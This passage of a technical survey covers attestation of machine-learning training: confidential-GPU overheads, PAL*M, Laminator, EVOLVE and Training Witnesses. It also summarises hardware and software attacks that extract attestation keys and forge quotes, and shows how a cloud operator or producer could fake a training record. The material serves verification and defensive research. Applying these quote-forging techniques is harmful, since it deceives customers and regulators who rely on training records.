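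The table brings the main results together. Figures that the studies gave as lost throughput appear here as overhead.

| Task | Study | Hardware and workload | Baseline | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, CPU | Chrapek and colleagues (2024) | Xeon with TDX; Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Ordinary VM | 3–8% |
| Inference, CPU | Chrapek and colleagues (2025) | Two Xeons with TDX; Llama 2 | Bare hardware | 12–24% |
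| Inference, one GPU | Zhu and colleagues | H100; Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Confidential mode off | 7% and none |
| Inference, one GPU | Chrapek and colleagues (2025) | H100 on Azure; Llama 2, 7B | Ordinary VM | 5–8% |
| Inference, one GPU | Wang and colleagues | H100 on Google Cloud; Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | Ordinary VM | 12–20% |
| Inference, one GPU | Asad and Grunseid | B200, standard software; Qwen3-8B | Ordinary VM | 52–64% |
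| Inference, one GPU | Asad and Grunseid | B200, corrected software; Qwen2.5-72B | Ordinary VM | Mostly under 1%, at worst 7% |
| Inference, eight GPUs | Asad and Grunseid | B200; MiniMax-M2.7 | Ordinary VM | 3–4% for long answers, 17% for short |
| Inference, B300 system | NVIDIA | B300; Qwen3.5-397B | Confidential mode off | 1–8% |
| Training, four GPUs | Lee and colleagues | Encryption in software; six models | No encryption | 768% on average |
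| Training, four GPUs | Lee and colleagues | Same, with larger batches of gradients; GPT-2 XL | No encryption | 203% |
| Training, eight GPUs | Asad and Grunseid | B200; 41B and 43B models | Ordinary VM | 11–13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |

The training figures do not include hashing the dataset inside the TEE, which adds further overhead in systems such as PAL*M. They also cover only one server. Confidential mode blocks the direct path between a GPU's memory and the network, so a cluster must send its gradients through the CPUs, as in the first row of the gradient example. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be slow but did not measure it.

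### Direct trusted links

The bounce buffer exists because a confidential VM has no reason to trust a device that the cloud operator plugged in. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), an industry standard for PCIe, gives it one. Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is called Trusted I/O. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains how AMD's works:

1. The device identifies itself to the confidential VM over an encrypted PCIe link.
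2. The VM checks the device's identity and firmware, and accepts or refuses it.
3. Once the VM has accepted the device, the hardware lets the device read and write the VM's private memory directly.

Data no longer have to pass through shared memory, and the CPU no longer has to encrypt them. AMD's attestation report shows whether the feature is present, so a remote verifier can take this into account.

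By the estimate above, a direct link would hardly speed up the invoice company's fine-tuning on one GPU, because copying the text already takes almost no time. Training on images would benefit more. Clusters would gain the most if both the network cards and the GPUs support TDISP, because gradients could then travel from GPU to network without a bounce buffer. The overhead of encrypting NVLink traffic would not change. Asad and Grunseid present these gains as a future direction and have not measured them.

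Processor support for trusted I/O is ahead of software support. AMD lists Trusted I/O as a feature of its EPYC 9005 processors. Intel said in AnandP's *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6* that its Xeon 6 processors had the necessary hardware and that operating systems and devices would probably be ready later in 2025. NVIDIA planned to support TDX Connect on Blackwell, and Microsoft planned to support it on future Azure machines.

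That schedule has slipped. In February 2026, Kardashevskiy (*PCI/TSM*) submitted code for the second of four planned phases of Linux support, which lets a VM accept a device. Direct access to private memory comes in the third phase. In March, Xu (*PCI/TSM*) proposed Intel's code for Linux 7.1 and called that target "quite aggressive". According to the description on LWN, this code only encrypts the link, which is a prerequisite for the rest. In September 2026, Intel was still collecting comments on a simplified interface for TDX Connect, and in October *CVM-Store* described TDISP as not yet widely available commercially.

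NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every connection in a rack of GPUs, according to VentureBeat. If it works as described, it could extend fast encrypted traffic beyond the eight GPUs of current servers, though VentureBeat gives no timings.

### Prices, hardware and lost tools

A slower job costs more even if the hourly price stays the same. If the confidential machine also costs more per hour, the two increases multiply:

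cost ratio = (1 + overhead) × (1 + price premium).

With an overhead of 13% and an assumed price premium of 10%, a training run would cost 1.13 × 1.10 = 1.24 times as much. None of the benchmarks isolates the premium, so a company needs a quote from its cloud provider. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity for a similar service on one H100, which raises the bill regardless of the hourly price.

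For small jobs, the choice between CPU and GPU can affect cost more than the TEE does. Chrapek and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of generating a million tokens with the smallest Llama 2, using Google Cloud's discounted spot prices for the CPUs. A confidential H100 cost up to twice as much as a CPU with TDX when it handled few requests at a time. The costs were equal at a batch size of 128, and longer inputs also favoured the GPU. The comparison covers only inference, and a CPU would be far too slow to fine-tune most language models.

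Availability limits the options further. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues found confidential H100s in regular service only at Azure and Google Cloud. The older and cheaper A100 has no confidential mode, and customers could not rent a confidential slice of an H100. Google's confidential machine type has one H100. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe requires a full eight-GPU system, so it doesn't help a company that needs two or four GPUs. Blackwell supports confidential mode on up to eight GPUs with encrypted links between them.

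Confidential mode reserved only 700 MB of a B200's 183 GB of memory. Energy use per token rose 29% in the slow Qwen3-8B test, although Asad and Grunseid write that energy use does not rise. The GPU drew 543 watts instead of 687, but it produced only 6,805 tokens per second instead of 11,137, which works out to 0.080 joules per token instead of 0.062.

To prevent leaks, confidential mode also disables detailed profiling of GPU programs and restricts the GPU's precise timers. One common timing function can return a negative duration. Some software uses that function to choose the fastest version of a GPU program, so without a correction it may choose a slow one. A debug mode restores part of the timing information, but it slows the job and distorts the measurement. Engineers can still profile the CPU side and time whole steps, which may be enough to see that training has slowed down but not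 to find the GPU program responsible.

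## PAL*M and the attestation of fine-tuning on a confidential GPU

A TEE keeps the cloud operator out of a fine-tuning job, but a quote from the start of the job shows only which software the machine loaded. The invoice company also wants to prove that this software read dataset C, started from base weights D and produced weights A. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and Aalto University have worked on this problem since 2024 under the name "property attestation". A program inside the TEE computes digests of an operation's inputs and outputs and includes them in the quote, so one signature covers the software and the files. The company can then prove facts about a dataset without showing it to anyone.

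### Laminator and small models

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, set out to make model cards verifiable. A model card is a short document in which a producer describes a model's training data, settings and test scores, and readers normally have to take the producer's word for all of it. Laminator runs each operation in an SGX enclave, which protects a single program. For training, it works as follows:

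1. Gramine, software that runs ordinary programs inside an enclave, hashes the Python code, PyTorch and the other program files. These digests become part of the enclave's identity.
2. The enclave reads the training data into protected memory and hashes them as it reads. It then trains on that same copy.
3. The enclave hashes the finished model and obtains a quote that covers the results.
4. The verifier looks up the enclave's identity in a list of the claims that each enclave may make. An enclave that computes statistics about a dataset, for example, cannot vouch for a model's accuracy.

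No program can compute where a dataset came from, so Laminator also accepts certificates from outside parties. It doesn't check whether the code is correct either. If a producer says that training used a certain algorithm to protect people's privacy, the quote can confirm that the enclave ran the code for that algorithm, but not that the programmers implemented it correctly.

On an Intel Xeon server, training in an enclave took at most 0.32% longer with hashing and quoting than without them. The relative overhead was much larger for single predictions. The smallest model took 0.75 milliseconds per prediction, and hashing and quoting added another 29.67 milliseconds, an overhead of almost 4,000%.

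To reduce this, Duddu and colleagues suggest that the hardware attest a signing key once, after which the enclave signs each prediction in software. They report an overhead of 0.17% to 1.17%, and Asokan repeats the range in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*. Both papers print ratios as percentages. For the smallest model, the method adds 0.88 milliseconds to a baseline of 0.75 milliseconds, which is an overhead of 117%. The correct range is 17% to 117%, which is still a large improvement.

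Laminator could not handle language models of a useful size. One of its test models, with 2 million parameters, took 3,564 minutes (about two and a half days) to make five passes over 37,500 film reviews on the CPU. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model, has about 4,000 times as many parameters. GPU support was only planned. The test datasets were at most 100 MB, whereas the Pile, a text collection for training language models, exceeds 800 GB and would not fit in the protected memory of most machines.

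### What goes into the quote

In January 2026, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in _PAL*M_, moved the method to a confidential VM with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. The system records different digests for each operation:

| Operation | Digests of inputs | Digests of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Dataset | Processed dataset |
| Dataset statistics | Dataset | Statistics |
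| Training | Dataset, settings, model architecture, tokenizer | Trained model |
| Fine-tuning | Base model, tokenizer, settings, method, dataset, any existing adapter | Fine-tuned model |
| Evaluation | Model, tokenizer, test set | Score |
| Answering a question | Question, model, tokenizer | Answer, and in a chat the history |

For the invoice model, the fine-tuning record would contain digests A, C and D and a digest of the settings. The settings include the number of passes over the data, so the cloud operator could not make one pass instead of three and still return a matching record. The evaluation record would also contain digest A, which would prevent the company from testing one set of weights and releasing another. The company could still evaluate several versions and publish only the best score.

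Verifiers connect the records by matching digests. Asokan explains that this is not straightforward, because training software works on tokenized text, whose digest differs from that of the dataset the supplier delivered. The preprocessing record links the two digests. It would also help against the cache attack described for SLSA, in which someone alters a stored tokenized copy but not the original dataset, because the altered copy would not match the output of the preprocessing step.

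The evidence reaches the verifier in seven steps:

1. Someone, perhaps the company, requests an operation and supplies its inputs and a challenge, a value that shows when the request was made.
2. The operator's host saves the inputs to disk, and the confidential VM reads them from there.
3. The VM runs the operation with the GPU's help and computes the digests.
4. The VM obtains a signed token from the GPU that describes its firmware, driver and configuration.
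5. The VM submits the operation's name, the challenge and the digests, including the GPU's evidence, to Intel's TDX module. The processor adds digests of the VM's image and of the TDX module, then protects the whole report with a secret key.
6. The host carries the report to Intel's quoting enclave, which checks that nobody has altered it and signs it. The result is the hardware quote.
7. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, compares the machine's digests with reference values from Intel and NVIDIA, and finally looks at the dataset and model.

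A valid GPU token alone would not prove that the VM used that GPU. The VM and the GPU therefore agree on session keys when the VM starts, and all later traffic between them depends on those keys. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain has passed verification.

The verifier does not have to be online during the job, so Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend a timestamp as the challenge for most operations. For answers to individual questions, they suggest random numbers that the verifier publishes with an expiry time, because a company could otherwise generate many answers and present the most flattering one.

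The PAL*M paper also checks the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of the messages. Tamarin found no way to forge an accepted quote or extract the secret keys. The model treats the VM and its GPU as a single trusted unit, so the check does not cover an operator who swaps the GPU. The model also assumes that the software inside the VM follows the protocol.

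### The gap between check and use

Training software often leaves a large dataset on disk and fetches each record when it needs it, a technique called memory mapping. The disk belongs to the cloud operator. If the VM hashes the whole file before training starts, the operator could supply the genuine file for hashing and an altered bank account number during training, and the digest in the quote would still be C. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

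The simplest defence is to load the whole dataset into the VM's protected memory and hash it there. In the fine-tuning tests, a dataset of about 52,000 instructions and answers took up less than 90 MB, so the invoice company's 50,000 questions and answers should fit easily.

For larger datasets, PAL*M hashes each record as the training software reads it. The software picks records at random, so an ordinary hash of the sequence would change from run to run. A multiset hash, which Clarke, Devadas and colleagues (2003), in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*, introduced, gives the same result in any order. For records d₁ to dₙ, it is

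H = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q,

where h turns a record and its index into a number, q is a large prime, and "mod q" means the remainder after division by q.

As a toy example, take three records and q = 101. Suppose the hashes of the records, each joined to its index, are 17, 45 and 88.

| What the disk delivers | Product | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1, 2 and 3 | 17 × 45 × 88 | 54 |
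| The same records in the order 3, 1, 2 | 88 × 17 × 45 | 54 |
| Record 2 with another account number | 17 × 12 × 88 | 75 |
| Record 3 on a request for 2, and 2 on a request for 3 | 17 × 63 × 29 | 52 |

The index in the last row serves the same purpose as the block's position in Sentry's lattice hash. The VM includes the index it requested in each record's hash, so swapping records changes their hashes.

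With a prime as small as 101, an attacker would soon find altered records that give 54, so the prototype uses a prime of 2,048 bits. Clarke and colleagues proved that, if h behaves like a perfectly random function, finding such a collision is as hard as the discrete logarithm problem. That problem is to find the exponent x given only g, q and the remainder of gˣ. Sentry's lattice hash uses addition instead of multiplication, and its security depends on the hardness of a different problem.

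Anyone who extends a dataset can update its hash with work proportional to the size of the change, as Maitin-Shepard, Tibouchi and Aranha (2016) explain in *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash*. If the supplier appended 100 questions to the invoice dataset, the company would multiply the old result by the hashes of the 100 new questions.

Suppliers usually publish an ordinary SHA-256 digest, which a verifier cannot compare with a multiset hash. PAL*M therefore offers a "proof of binding", an operation that reads the dataset, computes both values and puts them in one quote. At the measured 3.65 milliseconds per record, this would take about three minutes for the invoice data, and the company would need to do it only once.

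The method also requires the software to read every record exactly once, but fine-tuning often makes several passes over the data. Three passes would multiply in each hash three times, giving H³ mod q instead of H. A verifier who knew the number of passes could calculate that value from H, but Chantasantitam and colleagues do not describe this. For jobs that read only part of a dataset, they suggest a Merkle tree, which takes more work per record.

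### Two ways to divide the same minutes

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran each test five times on a server with an Intel Xeon Silver 4514Y and one H100 with 94 GB of memory. They trained GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters, on BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini by training small LoRA adapters.

PAL*M usually gives the added time as a share of the total time, which makes high overheads look smaller. Computing statistics on BookCorpus took 332 minutes without attestation and 577 with it. The published overhead is 42.5%, which is the extra 245 minutes divided by 577, but dividing by the 332-minute baseline gives 74%. The last column of the table divides by the baseline. The training, fine-tuning, dataset and MMLU rows are for data left on disk. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

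| Task | Without attestation | With attestation | Published figure | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics on BookCorpus | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 42.5% | 73.9% |
| Preprocessing 1% of BookCorpus | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 37.6% | 60.4% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B | 361.8 min | 369.6 min | 2.1% | 2.1% |
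| Fine-tuning Phi-4-Mini | 168.2 min | 170.5 min | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| One answer from Llama | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 66.4% | 198% |
| Chat of 50 questions with Llama | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 11.4% | 12.8% |

The published figure for Phi-4-Mini doesn't match its running times by either method. The abstract gives less than 11% for common operations, which include evaluation and chats, but two published figures in the table are higher.

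Most of the pattern comes from one nearly constant number. The multiset hash takes 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the task. Fine-tuning Llama takes about 300 milliseconds per record, so the hash hardly matters. Computing statistics takes only about 2.2, less than the hash itself. The overhead there would exceed 100% if the two did not partly overlap. (BookCorpus has 74 million records in these tests, which the paper mistakes for 74 million novels.)

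Loading the dataset into protected memory reduces this overhead to 0.02% for the statistics and to between 0.1% and 0.2% for fine-tuning. The invoice company's dataset is small enough that there is little reason to leave it on disk. Even without attestation, fine-tuning Gemma took 36 minutes longer with the data on disk than in memory. That difference is far larger than the time hashing adds, and Chantasantitam and colleagues do not explain it.

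The extra time for a single answer has another cause, hashing, which took the VM 27 of the 29 extra seconds. Nearly all of that went on Llama's 15 GB of weights, at about 0.55 GB per second, near the bottom of the range of CPU hashing rates given earlier for model signing. The chat of 50 questions needed almost exactly as much hashing time in total, because the VM hashed the weights once for the whole session. A service that kept the weights in protected memory and reused their digest could presumably avoid rehashing them for separate questions too. Fetching the quote and the GPU's token took only about a second.

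A faster multiset hash would speed up preprocessing. Chantasantitam and colleagues tried one based on elliptic curves, which works with much smaller numbers, and it cut the hashing overhead for the statistics by 47%. The running time of the simple version they used depends on the data, so it could leak information about a private dataset. Maitin-Shepard and colleagues' method avoids this leak.

None of these figures includes the slowdown from the TEE, because the baseline already runs inside TDX with the H100 in confidential mode. Wang and colleagues measured a slowdown of 11.5% to 20.2% for inference on the same combination. If that range held for the chat with Llama, attestation and the TEE together would make it 26% to 36% slower than on an unprotected machine. This estimate is rough, since they advise measuring the capacity of each model separately instead of assuming a fixed overhead.

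### The criticism of Atlas

Chantasantitam and colleagues consider Atlas the closest earlier system, but they object that its protection excludes the GPU. They also object that it hashes whole files, which leaves a gap between checking the data and using it when training software samples records from disk.

Spoczynski and colleagues concede the point about the GPU. The objection about hashing is plausible but harder to settle, because their paper does not describe how the prototype prevents files from being changed between hashing and training. The client that hashes the files runs in a separate container from the training code. If both read a file from the operator's disk, the operator could change it between the two reads. Loading the dataset into protected memory before hashing it would close the gap in Atlas too.

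Atlas also has a transparency log and linked records, which PAL*M leaves to others. The person who requests an operation in PAL*M may publish the quote in a log but doesn't have to, so they could withhold an embarrassing evaluation. The two designs would work well together, with PAL*M providing the evidence for a step and Atlas storing and linking it.

### One machine and one GPU

The biggest limit is scale. The prototype runs on one confidential VM with one GPU, and the model has to fit in that GPU's memory. That is enough for the invoice company, which could fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model in under five hours, but companies that produce large base models train them on thousands of GPUs.

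The multiset hash would be easy to extend to several machines. If four machines each trained on a quarter of the records, a verifier could multiply their four hashes to obtain the hash of the whole dataset. Attesting the training is harder because the machines constantly exchange gradients, so one corrupted machine could spoil the model even if all four hashed their data correctly. A verifier would need evidence from every machine and for every connection. PAL*M leaves this for future work.

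As an intermediate step, newer hardware could extend attested fine-tuning to the eight GPUs in one server. Asad and Grunseid describe joint evidence from TDX and Blackwell GPUs, which also encrypt their links to one another. Chantasantitam and colleagues expect their design to work on Blackwell but have not tested it there.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) is more pessimistic about using TEEs for this purpose, arguing that large models don't fit on one machine, let alone in its TEE, and that training clusters mix several kinds of chip. Its system, AFTune, therefore fine-tunes on ordinary accelerators at full speed, records cryptographic commitments as it goes, and uses CPU TEEs only for lightweight work.

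The threat model also excludes side channels and physical attacks, including attacks on the memory bus that can undermine the attestation quotes. Like the other systems, the design records which dataset was used but does not detect whether it was poisoned.

Asokan ends the slides by asking the audience whether the system addresses a real need and which technical mechanisms regulators would require. So far there is no reported case of a regulator asking for such a quote.

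### EVOLVE and what happens after the start

Even on one machine, the quote does not cover everything that happens inside the VM. It shows which software the VM started with and which digests that software reported. If an attacker exploits a flaw in PyTorch while the job is running, the quote still shows the expected starting software. *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, a Waterloo thesis that presents PAL*M, gives two examples: loading a malicious checkpoint, and corrupting the weights in memory after the VM has measured them.

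*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) follows PAL*M with EVOLVE, which adds proof that the requested operation ran and that no other code wrote its output. The paper's main example is a service that sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Both models are in the same VM, so a quote that covers the whole VM cannot show a customer who paid for the large model that it produced the answer.

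EVOLVE has two parts. While the developer compiles the program, a tool reroutes its memory writes through a monitor, except writes to local variables on the stack. It does the same for indirect calls, which jump to an address that the program determines only while running. The monitor is part of the VM's firmware, so its digest appears in the quote. For each request, it sets four flags:

| Flag | Starts at | Changes when |
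|---|---|---|
| Begin | 0 | Becomes 1 when the requested operation starts |
| Finish | 0 | Becomes 1 when the operation returns |
| Memory writes | 1 | Becomes 0 if the program tries to change the input, the monitor or the flags, or if other code tries to write the output |
| Indirect calls | 1 | Becomes 0 if the program jumps into the monitor's protected area or into another operation |

The quote contains the input, the output and the flags, and the verifier accepts the answer only if all four flags are 1. If a hijacked small model tries to overwrite the large model's answer, the monitor blocks the write and the third flag becomes 0. Chantasantitam and colleagues proved mathematically that the functions making these decisions meet their specifications, but did not verify the rest of the monitor.

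The evaluation of EVOLVE on TDX used decision trees and small neural networks, the largest of which took up 29 MB. The baseline was the same program in the same kind of VM, without the monitor.

| Cost | Result |
|---|---|
| Building the program | 15–18% longer |
| One request, decision trees | 7% overhead on average |
| One request, neural networks | 113% on average, 273% at worst |
| Largest delay in absolute terms | 1.9 milliseconds |

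Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so the percentage overhead is highest for small networks that compute little between writes. The percentages may also be exaggerated, because the request times include only 0.02 milliseconds for what the paper calls quote generation. That figure seems to cover the processor's internal report but not the signature that a remote customer needs. Laminator's SGX quotes took 15 to 32 milliseconds. If both measurements included a delay of that size, the extra 1.9 milliseconds would be a much smaller share of the total.

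EVOLVE cannot yet protect the invoice company's fine-tuning. It works with programs that run directly on the firmware, without an operating system kernel, but NVIDIA's drivers for confidential GPUs require a kernel. Its monitor also cannot detect what the GPU writes to GPU memory, where most of the weights change during fine-tuning.

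## Forged hardware quotes, and checking training without trusted hardware

Atlas and PAL\*M both rely on hardware quotes, and a quote is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. In autumn 2025, researchers extracted such keys from Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000 and used them to forge quotes that passed verification.

### Attacks through the memory slot

On current servers, a TEE's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). An attacker who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and infer secrets from them. Intel's older SGX for PCs prevented this by varying the encryption with every write, but it protected at most 512 MB. Intel dropped that defence in the server version to protect up to 1 TB, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

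Three attacks from 2025 exploit this with an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. The interposer for one of them, Battering RAM, cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham. It redirects memory accesses, which let the researchers read and alter data inside SGX. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, they also say that it "breaks SEV's attestation feature on fully patched systems".

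WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the traffic. The researchers used it to extract an SGX attestation key, which they said would let any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (The Hacker News, 2025). They used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain project, and received the network's secret seed.

The same team's next attack, TEE.fail, targeted DDR5, the memory in newer servers. They attacked an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully up to date and extracted the key that certifies quote-signing keys. Anyone with that key can sign a TDX or SGX quote with any content, on any computer, without a TEE. The result on AMD was narrower, because Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from a program inside a SEV-SNP confidential VM but not the processor's attestation key. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with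 evidence from a different computer while their own workload ran unprotected.

Earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives the time needed as about 15 minutes, while a report quoted by Schneier in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* gives it as three minutes. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a machine's owner already has.

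Two attacks from 2026 need no interposer. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) forged SEV-SNP attestation reports using only software. Their attacker controls the hypervisor and the boot firmware, both of which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted, and makes the security processor set up its memory protection incorrectly. AMD acknowledged the flaw after the researchers reported it in August 2025. According to its full title, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the "root VCEK seed" on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, also using only software. AMD processors sign their attestation reports with the VCEK.

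| Attack | Products | Access and budget | Keys or quotes obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV on DDR4 servers | Brief physical access, under €50 | Access to SGX memory; broken SEV attestation |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on DDR4 servers | Physical access, under $1,000 | SGX attestation key and forged quotes |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers | Physical access, under $1,000 | Intel certification key and forged quotes; on AMD, only keys inside a VM |
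| FABRICKED | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of hypervisor and firmware | Forged attestation reports |
| Insecure Despite Proven Updated | AMD EPYC Milan | Software only | Root VCEK seed |

### A false record for the invoice model

Suppose the cloud operator has agreed to make three passes over dataset C inside a TDX machine. Instead, it makes only one pass, on an ordinary server, and delivers the resulting weights, with digest A. It then uses a stolen key to sign a quote that lists the expected software, the company's challenge, digests A, C and D, and settings that specify three passes.

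The company's verifier finds a signature that leads back to Intel, software digests that match the golden values, and the right challenge. Every later check then relies on the false record. Atlas would link it to the evaluation record, a C2PA manifest could include the quote as an assertion, and the transparency log would preserve it all permanently. Customers' checks of the company's signature on the weights would also succeed, because the company did sign those weights.

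PAL\*M's safeguard against a substituted GPU would not help, because there is no confidential VM here to run it. The company would also expose its secrets if it released the dataset's decryption key to any machine with a valid quote.

### The owner as attacker

Battering RAM lists rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and law enforcement as possible attackers, along with anyone who can tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping. An outsider would have a hard time getting physical access at a large cloud provider. The Ritual essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres.

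The company itself has an easier method. It can buy one TDX server, extract the key at leisure, and sign records for models that it trained anywhere, on any data. Its customers would see valid quotes from a genuine Intel processor. A regulator who suspects the producer therefore faces an attacker with unlimited physical access to the server. Even an honest owner may have a compromised processor. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, on Intel's forum, Elod points out that someone could have stolen the key from a second-hand processor months or years before the owner installed it.

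In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists the 4th and 5th generations of Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as newly affected, and says it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption, so the affected processors will stay vulnerable.

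Chuang and colleagues reply that actual use no longer matches this threat model. The makers designed server TEEs for data centres whose operator provides physical security, but many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. The makers' position is consistent and adequate for a customer who fears remote intruders, but not for a training record meant to check the machine's owner. It also doesn't apply to FABRICKED, which stays within AMD's stated threat model.

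### Tying a quote to a known place

A verifier can reject quotes from processors in unknown hands. Intel's method is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, which Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. It works as follows:

1. The owner, or someone acting for it, signs a statement containing the machine's identity number, the owner's name and a validity period.
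2. The verifier compares that number with the one in the machine's attestation evidence.
3. If they match, the verifier reports the owner's name, and the customer decides whether that owner is acceptable.

A customer of the invoice company could insist on a machine owned by a major cloud provider. Quotes signed with a key from the company's own server would then fail, because no provider has endorsed that server. The customer still has to trust whoever signs the endorsement, and ownership doesn't prove that the building is secure. Under the draft, individual endorsements can't be revoked, although Intel's software makes them expire after five years by default. Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset when a machine changes owner. The reset gives the machine a new identity number and makes old endorsements useless.

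According to the Ritual essay, Microsoft's Azure already signs evidence that a confidential VM runs in its cloud, but Google's ordinary confidential VMs do not come with such a signature. Google publishes the firmware for those VMs, so someone could run it on their own TDX server and obtain a quote that looks the same. The essay also says that nobody has announced an equivalent of Intel's endorsement for AMD.

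Proof of Cloud, a project by several blockchain companies, has people inspect particular machines and vouch for their location. It plans to publish the results in an append-only log, but the public could not yet search the log when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared.

Revocation is weaker against these attacks than against ordinary software flaws. Intel issues updated components, and verifiers can then tell whether a machine has them, a process that *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* calls TCB Recovery. But the machine in TEE.fail had every update. Intel could revoke an individual key, but someone would first have to notice the theft, which is hard because a forged quote looks like a genuine one.

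A log run by someone other than the producer could provide clues to forgery, such as a processor that appears to have completed more training than it had time for, or a logged job that the cloud provider has no record of. A forger who claimed a plausible amount of work on a server it owned would leave neither clue.

### Training Witnesses

The alternative is to check the calculations. Repeating the whole run would need no trusted chip, but it would take as much computation as the original training, and an honest repetition rarely matches the original run exactly. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) instead repeat a random sample of steps on the trainer's own hardware, where the same compiled program gives identical results.

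A program called the prover runs beside the training job and writes a signed chain of records, the tape. The tape starts with digests of the initial weights, the training function and the prover's own code. For each update of the weights, the prover then does the following:

1. It records short fingerprints of the weights, the batch of data, and the optimizer state (the running averages that many training methods keep for each weight).
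2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It derives a random number from these records and a secret. With a 1% check rate, about one update in 100 is selected.
4. For a selected update, it repeats the calculation from the saved starting point and compares the results.

The order matters because the trainer must commit to a result before learning whether the prover will check it. The trainer also cannot keep restarting until the sample misses the cheating, because the verifier registers each attempt and rejects aborted runs.

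#### Fingerprints for weights and data

Hashing billions of weights at every update would be slow, so the prover first reduces each weight matrix θ to a smaller one, θQ, and hashes that. Q is a fixed matrix whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. As a toy example, let a row have two weights, 2 and 1, and let Q be the single column (0.6, 0.8). The fingerprint before hashing is

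2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

Changing the first weight to 3 gives 2.6, which exposes the change. Changing the weights to 6 and −2 gives 3.6 − 1.6 = 2.0 again, so this change goes undetected. With *l* columns, a change has to affect at least *l* + 1 weights in a row to go undetected.

For the data, the tape contains a secure digest of each batch and a fingerprint of every run of L tokens,

H = d₁aᴸ⁻¹ + d₂aᴸ⁻² + … + d_L mod p,

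where the d's are token numbers and a and p are fixed. For tokens 4, 7 and 2, with a = 10 and p = 97, H is 472 mod 97, or 84. A customer who has the invoice company's test questions could compute their fingerprints and search the tape for them. This would reveal exact copies in the training data, but not rephrased questions.

Without repeating any training, the verifier checks the signatures and the order of the records, confirms that the sampling followed the rule, and examines the recorded results of the replays. It also computes the fingerprint of the released weights and looks for it on the tape, which would catch a company that trained one model and released another. Liu and Sharma ran this check on a single processor core, and its memory use did not grow with the length of the tape.

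#### What the sample catches

Suppose the invoice model needs 4,700 updates, about three passes over 50,000 examples in batches of 32. At a 1% check rate, the prover repeats about 47 of them. If the trainer uses undeclared data in *k* updates, and replaying any of those updates always exposes it, the chance of escaping detection is 0.99ᵏ.

An attacker who slips one undeclared example into each of 320 updates has a 4% chance of escaping detection. Packing the same 320 examples into ten batches raises that chance to 90%. A 10% check rate would lower it to 35% but would require ten times as many replays. In their tests, Liu and Sharma spread the attacks evenly over the run, which makes them easier to detect. They report near-certain detection of any amount of data large enough for a meaningful poisoning attack.

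The mathematical guarantee is much weaker for a trainer who edits weights directly and designs the edit to escape the fingerprint. When the prover repeats an update, it records only one randomly chosen weight for exact comparison. If the edit affects 100 weights out of two billion, the guaranteed chance of detection for that update is

0.01 × 100 / 2,000,000,000,

or one in two billion. In practice, edits that escape the fingerprint may do little. Liu and Sharma tried to optimize harmful changes against it in a model with 100 million parameters, and the fingerprint detected all the resulting models they plotted.

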